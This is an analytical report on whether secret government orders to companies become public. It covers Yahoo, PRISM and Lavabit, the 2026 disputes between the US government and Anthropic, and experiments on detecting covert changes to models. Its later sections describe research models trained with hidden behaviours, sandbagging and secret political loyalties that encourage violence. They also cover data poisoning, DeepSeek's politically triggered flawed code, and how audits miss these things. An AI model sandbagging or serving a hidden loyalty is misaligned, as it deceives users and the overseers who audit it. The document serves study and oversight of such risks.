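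EFF's lawsuit eventually forced the release of more than 70 FISA Court rulings. More than seven years after the law passed, officials released seven more, which they described as the last of the court's significant opinions from the period. One of the seven, with its date blacked out, approves surveillance and orders technical assistance, but EFF doesn't connect it to Yahoo. Nobody has identified a published order as the one Yahoo received, so outsiders still can't use that order to check the competing accounts.

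#### What this means for a changed model

Yahoo's security team found the government surveillance program within weeks, while looking for intruders. That is encouraging, because a team that tests an AI model for dangerous behaviour might similarly notice that somebody had retrained it. But the discovery stayed inside Yahoo for well over a year, because an executive who knew about the order could declare the problem solved.

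Not telling the security team about the order may even have made the secret less safe. The emptywheel post argues that team members who hadn't been told about the FISA order weren't bound by its secrecy, so Yahoo could sue them for breaking their employment agreements, but the government couldn't jail them for disclosing it. No court seems to have tested that argument, and an employee at an AI developer would take a considerable risk by relying on it.

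### How the secrecy ended

| Case | Demand | Who inside knew | Time until public | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill, 2004 | One customer's records | Merrill | 6 years for his name, 11 for the letter's contents | His lawsuit |
| Yahoo's court case, 2007 | Help monitoring foreigners' email | Lawyers and compliance staff | Over 1 year for the ruling, over 5 for Yahoo's name | A redacted ruling, then a press report after the PRISM leak |
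| PRISM, 2007 | A continuing supply of targets' data | A few people at each company | 6 years | A leak by a contractor |
| Lavabit, 2013 | Keys that protected all customers | The owner | Weeks for the closure, under a year for the reason | The closure, then litigation |
| Yahoo's scanner, 2015 | A search of all incoming email | Executives, lawyers and some engineers | About a year and a half | Former employees who spoke to a reporter |

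Leaks exposed PRISM and the email scanner, and the attention to PRISM helped reveal that Yahoo was the company in the earlier court case. That case was the only one of the five first made public by official declassification, which left out the company's name. Litigation made Merrill's letter public and explained why Lavabit had closed. Internal monitoring found the scanner but didn't make it public. No inspector exposed any of the five, although the Justice Department's inspector general did uncover the FBI's false emergency letters to phone companies.

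The two cases that became public through lawsuits involved small firms whose owners could decide alone to fight. The leaks came from large organizations, where more people knew something and some of them objected. An order to retrain a frontier model would probably involve enough people to make a leak plausible. The order would be less likely to leak if a few engineers could do the work without anyone else testing the result.

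Lavabit's shutdown was the only case in which ordinary users noticed anything. PRISM and the scanner copied messages without changing what customers saw. Users could notice more if a model were retrained, because its answers would change, unless the new behaviour appeared only in rare conversations.

### The orders nobody has exposed

Nobody can calculate from these five known cases how often secret orders become public, because the total number of comparable orders is unknown. If the government issued six, secrecy almost always fails, but if it issued 5,000, secrecy almost always holds.

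The number of secret demands is certainly large. Apple told a court that it had received about 590 gag orders of unlimited or indefinite length in the first eight months of 2016, according to The New York Times. But most secret demands are routine requests for data that few people would bother to expose, so they're a poor basis for estimating how often an order to change a product would become public.

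The known cases are also skewed towards orders that somebody wanted to fight. Merrill and Yahoo went to court, Levison closed his business, and Menn's sources were upset with their employer. If a company helped willingly and its staff approved, there might be no one to sue or talk to a reporter. Most of the five also had a judge's approval or a basis in statute. If officials knew an order was illegal, they would have more reason to hide it, but the employees who received it would have more reason to expose it. It is unclear from these cases which effect is stronger.

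Secret orders can also take years to become public. If an AI developer received an order in 2024 and it took as long to emerge as the contents of Merrill's letter, the public would learn of it in 2035. Frontier models have been in wide use for only a few years, so the absence of a known case is weak evidence that none exists.

Secret orders therefore probably stay hidden longer than the known cases suggest, because the slowest disclosures haven't happened yet. Even so, important facts stayed hidden for more than a year in every known case except Lavabit's.

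## What disputes between governments and AI developers show

Most of the secret orders to email companies took years to become public, but the US government's disputes with AI developers in 2026 usually became public within days, because officials and companies argued in the press and in open court. As far as outsiders know, no gag order applied to any of these disputes. They are good evidence of what officials do when a developer refuses, but much weaker evidence about developers that agree.

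### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin lists these facts as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

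The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake could do.

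The Pentagon held that the president and his appointees should decide which lawful operations the military carries out, and that a supplier should have no veto. Anthropic agreed that the government should make military decisions. The two sides disagreed about whether a company may sell the military a model and still exclude some lawful uses of it.

Hegseth delivered his three-day ultimatum to Amodei in person on February 24, 2026. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and also to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. The two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is essential and the second that it is dangerous. Bloomberg Law reported the story the same day in *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

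Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

### The government's case

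The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. It used two procurement laws that let officials keep a supplier out of sensitive systems if its products could let someone sabotage or manipulate them. Michael's four-page memo gave the reasons:

- Anthropic wanted terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law does.
- It wanted an approval role in operations. Michael later explained that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits.
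- It used the negotiations for publicity and became increasingly hostile in the press.
- Its leaders had questioned a use of Claude in a military operation.

Michael also warned that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war.

A commander can't plan around a tool that might refuse an order, and phoning a company for permission during an operation would be absurd. Thayer (2026) makes this serious argument for the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thinks a vendor creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

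The government stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off after Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Its lawyers then argued that the real danger was the next version, because Anthropic could secretly train different behaviour into a model before delivering it.

Lin was unconvinced and pointed out that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it, and that the government had not explained why those tests would miss a hidden bias. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal. The government was also working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding security flaws.

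The government's lawyers later told a judge that the Pentagon might miss a change the developer had secretly made to Claude Gov, even though the Pentagon holds the model and can test it as much as it likes. The lawyers had a motive to exaggerate the danger. But if they were right, outsiders, who can't test Claude Gov at all, would have little chance of noticing a secret change that the Pentagon had ordered.

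### Two courts, two results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, restored Anthropic's products in April, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, though the Pentagon remained free to buy AI from other companies. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them.

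The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

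Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the second law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended. The majority decided that good intentions are no defense, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". When Anthropic objected that it has no kill switch, the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

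Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate deception, whereas Anthropic had enforced its limits openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two rulings differ on motive. Lin thought officials were retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit thought they were reacting to its refusal of a contract term. The evidence better supports Lin's view, because Michael's memo lists the company's conduct in the press as a reason its risk level rose. The refusal explains why the Pentagon would change suppliers, but it explains less well why Hegseth told every military contractor to stop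 dealing with Anthropic.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

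Unless that happens, the government can pressure developers without using powers to compel assistance. It never had to prove that the Defense Production Act lets it remove a usage policy, because it could make it very expensive for Anthropic to keep its policy. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### What other developers agreed to

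In March, six Democratic senators wrote to OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI. According to the letters, each company had reportedly agreed in principle to supply or host models for the military under an "any lawful use" standard (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

The senators asked what protections the contracts contained. Some of their questions concern detection directly:

- What auditing and performance monitoring does the company ensure through its contract or by technical means?
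- If the contract allows engineers with security clearances to work inside the military's systems, how can they alert company leaders who have no clearance?
- When would the company tell Congress about unlawful use, and does the contract limit its freedom to do so?

If Mark Warner, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had to ask for these terms by letter, ordinary outsiders are unlikely to know them.

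OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. If OpenAI can run its own classifiers on the Pentagon's use, as it says, it has a monitoring right that Anthropic lacks. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the deal's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to staff that leaked within days. He is no more neutral than OpenAI, because he was attacking a rival that had just taken over his customer. An inspector could settle whether the safety layer works by checking whether OpenAI's classifiers have ever flagged anything and who received the alert.

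### The Fable 5 directive

The next dispute began on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released two new models. Mythos 5 went to a limited group of trusted organizations. Fable 5 was a public version with extra safeguards against cyberattacks.

That day the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones in that time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

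#### Legal basis and reasons

The government did not at first publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The Act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites researchers who doubt whether export rules were meant to cover AI models.

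Anthropic said officials were worried about a reported way around the models' safeguards. It considered the workaround minor and common to other companies' models. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the letter also gave a broader reason, Lutnick's fear that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The two explanations are compatible, since those officials could use such a workaround.

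#### How it became public and how it ended

Anthropic announced the order that same evening and said it disagreed but would comply, according to AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Reuters had obtained a copy by June 15.

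On June 26 the government let a small set of vetted users back into Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic never challenged the controls in court, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, did sue.

This was a real order that a developer obeyed, and the public heard of it within hours. But keeping it secret was never practical, because customers around the world would have noticed that the models had disappeared. The department doesn't publish its letters to chip companies, and a letter might also stay private if users couldn't see its effects.

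Export law lets officials stop a company from supplying a model, but it gives them no obvious power to order the company to change it. They could still offer to lift a restriction in return for changes. HSF Kramer says that Anthropic worked with the government to address its concerns before the controls ended. Those concerns were about weak safeguards, which few people would object to fixing, but the same kind of bargaining could produce a less welcome change without any order to retrain the model.

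### Memorandum 11 and requests without an order

Officials were also building closer routine contact with developers. On June 2 the president signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Three days later he issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI and the national security agencies. Its policy, quoted in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), is to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications". HSF Kramer adds that the government had proposed standard contract terms that would let it use any AI it buys as it chooses. Those terms could make the Pentagon's demand to Anthropic a normal condition of selling to any agency.

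The pre-release reviews are voluntary, and their stated purpose is to catch dangerous cyber abilities. Forrest expects the benchmarks used to select models for review to be classified. If officials asked for a change during a review, the public would have no earlier version to compare with the released model.

Companies might also find it hard to decline the reviews. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary they are, given that the government restricted Fable 5 ten days after the order even though Anthropic had already given officials a preview. Later that month, OpenAI reportedly staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

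The latest known request concerns cryptography research. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause that research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

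The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

There are good reasons to keep such findings quiet until engineers can fix the affected systems. But the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could also benefit from a delay. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more without knowing the findings, which the request would have kept within a small group.

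### What a developer can see on a classified network

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic argued in a lawsuit that it cannot monitor its models on classified networks. By August the government no longer disputed this, and Lin's order describes the arrangement in some detail.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene |
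| Who can see the results | Anthropic | Not Anthropic |
| Usage policy | Anthropic can enforce it, for example by banning accounts | A contractual promise that Anthropic cannot enforce technically |

Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts. Its role is to deliver the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. Updating the model means training a new one to replace it.

An inspector general with the right clearance could still use the risk scores to find high-scoring prompts and ask what officials were doing. That would work only if the system keeps the scores, the inspector knows they exist, and the classifier can detect the kind of misuse involved.

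Anthropic's best remaining source of information may be its customer's complaints. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic learned of the problem and helped to fix it. If Claude refused an agency's task, the agency might likewise have to explain the task to Anthropic to get the refusal lifted. The real-time phone call that Michael objected to would have had a similar effect, because the Pentagon would have revealed that it wanted an exception by asking for one.

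A developer knows less about how a government uses its model when the government gets the model through a contractor. If the military uses Claude inside another company's software, Anthropic may hear about an operation only if the contractor tells it. The contractor may be reluctant to do so because it has its own relationship with the Pentagon to protect.

### The Venezuela raid and the Minab strike

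On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense software contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the raid. Anthropic suggested to the court that there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

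Michael took the incident much more seriously, writing that it raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. An official responsible for soldiers' lives could reasonably want to know why a supplier was asking. But Michael never identified anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and the government's records do not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the law or something else.

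The question then became one of the stated reasons for excluding the company. A developer that can't see how the military uses its model can do little besides ask, and other developers now know that asking can count against them.

The war with Iran began on February 28, the day after Trump's ban. Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026).

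In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Not knowing was convenient for him, but it is also what one would expect from the court record.

Nothing public suggests that officials meant to hit a school, so the strike looks like a terrible mistake rather than government-directed misuse. It still shows how hard it can be for a developer to find out how its model was used. The strike was front-page news and the developer had good reason to find out whether its model had been involved, yet more than three months later its chief executive couldn't say. He would be even less likely to learn of an unlawful use that nobody had reported.

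### Why quiet compliance is hard to see

| Pressure | Government's means | Company's response | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All lawful uses" clause, fall 2025 | Contract terms | Anthropic refused two uses | Press reports in early 2026 |
| Threat to compel supply, February 2026 | Defense Production Act | Anthropic refused | Press reports the same day |
| Exclusion from government work, February 2026 | Procurement law | Anthropic sued | Trump and Hegseth announced it |
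| Fable 5 directive, June 2026 | Export controls | Anthropic complied | Anthropic announced it the same day |
| Staggered release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | A request | OpenAI limited access | Press reports |
| Pause in cryptography research, December 2026 | A request | No pause announced | Press reports |

In all six cases officials used contracts, procurement rules, export controls, threats or requests. As far as is publicly known, they did not use any of the secret powers they could use on an AI developer. One possible reason is that they rarely need to, because a government that is also a huge customer can get a lot from a company just by asking.

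The last two rows are mildly encouraging, because reporters learned of those requests even though the companies had not started a public dispute. Pressure on a leading developer seems hard to hide, at least when it affects a product launch or a whole field of research. But, as with the orders to email companies, nobody knows how many other requests stayed secret, and a request about one user or one classified model would involve far fewer people.

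The list also overrepresents Anthropic, which appears in five of the six rows, mostly because it made its refusals public. Much of what the public knows about Claude Gov, including the risk scores, comes from Anthropic's lawsuit. A developer that accepts the Pentagon's terms has no such lawsuit to make the details public, and it has commercial reasons to say little about them. The accusations against Chinese developers have a similar gap, because there is no refusal to report when a developer helps willingly.

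Even Anthropic quietly cooperated with the government in some areas while fighting it in others. In April, while the two were in court, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. The public knows little about how the agency uses it.

Developers may also refuse less often after seeing Anthropic lose government business over two restrictions and then lose its appeal. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk. HSF Kramer advises companies facing similar measures to consider negotiating instead of suing. If they follow this advice, future disagreements will produce fewer court records. If Anthropic had accepted the clause in January, the public would probably know roughly as much about its terms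 as it does about xAI's.

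## What experiments show about finding a hidden change in a model

Outsiders could test a model for changes its developer secretly made for a government, even if no lawsuit or press report revealed them. Their chances of finding a change depend largely on what kind it is. Standard tests should catch a general political bias fairly easily, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026). A hidden behaviour, such as writing faulty code only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt, is harder to find because the developer doesn't tell ordinary users about it and they rarely see it.

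Researchers measure how hard these behaviours are to find by planting them in models and asking other people or AI models to look for them.

### Auditing games

Researchers call this kind of contest an auditing game. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, four teams with different levels of access to a model looked for its hidden objective, which was to exploit the way its training scored it. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly had a 0% success rate in that study under realistic conditions.

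The three-out-of-four result doesn't show how often auditors raise false alarms, because the game included no harmless models designed to look suspicious. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included such models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. A team of three or four auditors received five models and had to work out which were sandbagging, that is, performing worse on tests than they could.

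In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, write any prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missed a sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They identified the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, compared with an average of two and a half from tossing a coin for each model.

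This was one team, and its opponents were trying hard to fool it, but a government that wanted to keep a change secret presumably would too. The auditors also had the weights, which outsiders don't have for the leading American models. The auditors' failure somewhat supports the government's claim in the Anthropic case that the Pentagon's tests could miss a hidden change in Claude.

False alarms matter more when the truth is secret, because a developer under a gag order could not confirm an accusation and an innocent developer would struggle to prove that no order existed. The public would have little evidence besides the test, and a test that flags three out of three harmless models is of little use.

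### Success rates by type of access

Games with human auditors are slow and expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated them. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to reveal it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

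| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| An ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus automated tools that start the model's answer for it, make it write the user's side or bypass the chat format | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat, plus tools that read or alter the model's internal activity | About the same as chat alone, on average |

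The first row applies to an outsider testing a closed model through a chat window. The most successful tools require more control over the model than a chat window gives.

Looking inside the models helped surprisingly little. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the tools often turned up the right clue but the investigator failed to use it. In one case, a tool pointed to the formatting of programming competitions, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, so a more capable model might get more out of the same tools.

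Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The investigator's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points over ordinary chat. Nobody knows which group a model altered for a government would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour is less narrowly defined.

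One of the 14 behaviours resembles a change aimed at a single customer. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model kept producing users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A model trained to single out a group may reveal who the group is, even to a tester who doesn't belong to it.

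### Looking for a secret loyalty

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that exists when someone has deliberately made a model serve a particular party's interests without telling the people who use or inspect it. That party could be a government.

Lamerton and Roger built models of three sizes that secretly favoured one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met these conditions.

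Auditors then tried five ways of prompting the models to reveal the loyalty, with different amounts of prior knowledge:

- They found nothing when they knew only that a model can have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty.
- They still found nothing when they knew what kind of user set off the behaviour.
- When they knew which politician the model favoured, their best method worked 17% of the time, and most methods did much worse.

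Petri, the automatic testing program, did no better unless it was told both the politician and the condition. When it was told both, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training, so a tester needs an unaltered copy of the model for comparison.

Auditors could list the parties that a model might serve and test each one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have an advantage because these loyalties favour a specific party. The advantage should be greater if the suspect is a government, because the list is short. Someone worried about an order from Washington would start with the president, the governing party and the intelligence agencies. Guessing the condition that triggers the loyalty is harder, since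 each guess has to be tested against each party. Lamerton and Roger think that searching every combination would take too much computing power, so auditors would have to choose the most plausible ones.

Screening the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate random samples of the data for signs of trouble. When one example in eight was harmful, five of the seven that received the worst rating were harmful. When about one in 32 was harmful, one of the three that received the worst rating was harmful. These results would be enough to start an investigation, though the samples were small and better-disguised data might go undetected. But outsiders rarely see a developer's training data, and under a secret order the people who had it would have been told to keep quiet.

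### Tests of DeepSeek's models

Outsiders have also tested models that no researcher had altered. The most detailed example is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 directly, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the results.

CrowdStrike gave R1 50 coding tasks and varied a line about who the code was for. The line was irrelevant to the task, so it should not have affected the code's quality. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the line, for a total of 30,250 prompts. An AI judge rated the security of each answer. In a sample that a person also rated, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

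Without any such line, 19% of R1's code had security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often planned the whole task in its visible reasoning before refusing.

CrowdStrike tried many versions of the line and collected only 250 answers for each, so the figure for Tibet could be partly chance. The overall pattern is more convincing because mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure.

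The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for more general weaknesses. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.
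- AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's.
- With a common trick for getting around safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The last two results look more like weak safety training than a secret order, since anyone can exploit these flaws, including China's rivals.

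CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% when asked in English, so a tester who used only English would have missed most of the bias. NIST's May 2026 report on a newer DeepSeek model, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, covers only capability and cost, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's bias has changed.

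CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results, he declared that "American AI dominates". The department has strong reason to look for Chinese influence in a model, but it would be an awkward source of evidence for a change that the US government had ordered.

### Why the tests can't identify an order

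CrowdStrike doesn't know why R1 writes worse code when a prompt mentions Tibet, and it doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to do so. It suggests that the worse code may be a side effect of training R1 to comply with China's rule on "core socialist values". That training may have taught R1 to treat certain subjects as bad, and the model may then have learned to behave badly in general when those subjects come up, even in code. Researchers have seen narrow training cause broader bad behavior before, and they call this emergent misalignment.

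A secret order could produce the same rise in flawed code, but so could a cautious company that went further than the rules required, or a bias in the text that R1 learned from. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, accuses DeepSeek of serving the Chinese state and blames the company's censorship on Chinese law, but that law is public. To tell these explanations for the flawed code apart, an investigator would need the training records or the instructions given to DeepSeek's staff, and the published weights contain neither.

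Testing other Chinese models in the same way would help a little. If developers under the same public rules produced models without this flaw, the rules would be a weaker explanation. But the tests still wouldn't show whether DeepSeek followed an order or made its own decision.

The same difficulty arises when no government is involved. In July 2025, people found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports xAI's explanation that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it by asking Grok more questions. The case shows that people can notice undisclosed favouritism in a widely used model, at least when the favoured person is someone they would readily suspect.

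### Is a service running the model it claims to run?

Even if researchers found nothing wrong with DeepSeek's published weights, the company's own app could be running a different model. Researchers have developed tests for this kind of substitution, mainly to catch companies that charge for an expensive model and supply a cheaper one.

Cai, Shi and colleagues compared several methods for detecting a swapped model in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). Earlier work had shown that a program could tell different models apart by their writing about 98% of the time. The same approach did no better than guessing when Cai and colleagues used it to distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself. Asking the model what it was revealed its family name at best. A statistical comparison of many answers worked better on some large models, but it failed when the provider swapped only a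 fifth of the answers.

The strongest software method compares the probabilities a model gives each possible next word. It works only if the provider reveals those probabilities and the tester has a trusted copy of the model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test was reliable against a provider determined to cheat.

Testing has improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that needs only the text of 200 answers and costs less than 16 cents. The test looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to produce. When a substitute model produced one answer in ten, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. It wrongly flagged honest services no more than 7% of the time.

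In one of the three failures, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary settings. The test never caught the substitute when it wrote one in ten of the answers, even with 400 answers, and caught it only 7% of the time when it wrote a quarter of 200 answers. This matters a lot for detecting a retrained model, because a lightly retrained copy could be even closer to the original than the previous release was. In ordinary conversation, Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models gave almost the same word probabilities as the models they came from.

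The test also needs the weights of the claimed model, so outsiders can use it on DeepSeek's service but not on Claude or ChatGPT. Outside auditors of commercial services typically see only what users see, not internal logs, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out. They could save a closed model's answers and compare them with later ones, but developers often update their models for ordinary reasons, so a difference would be weak evidence of a hidden change.

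### What outsiders never get to test

All of these experiments assume that the tester can reach the altered model. If a developer retrained a separate copy for one suspect, every researcher's account would connect to the normal model. Only the suspect could notice the change, perhaps by asking the same questions from a friend's account, but few people would think to try. The same is true of hidden instructions that the developer adds to one account, and because these aren't in the weights, even a complete examination of the model would miss them.

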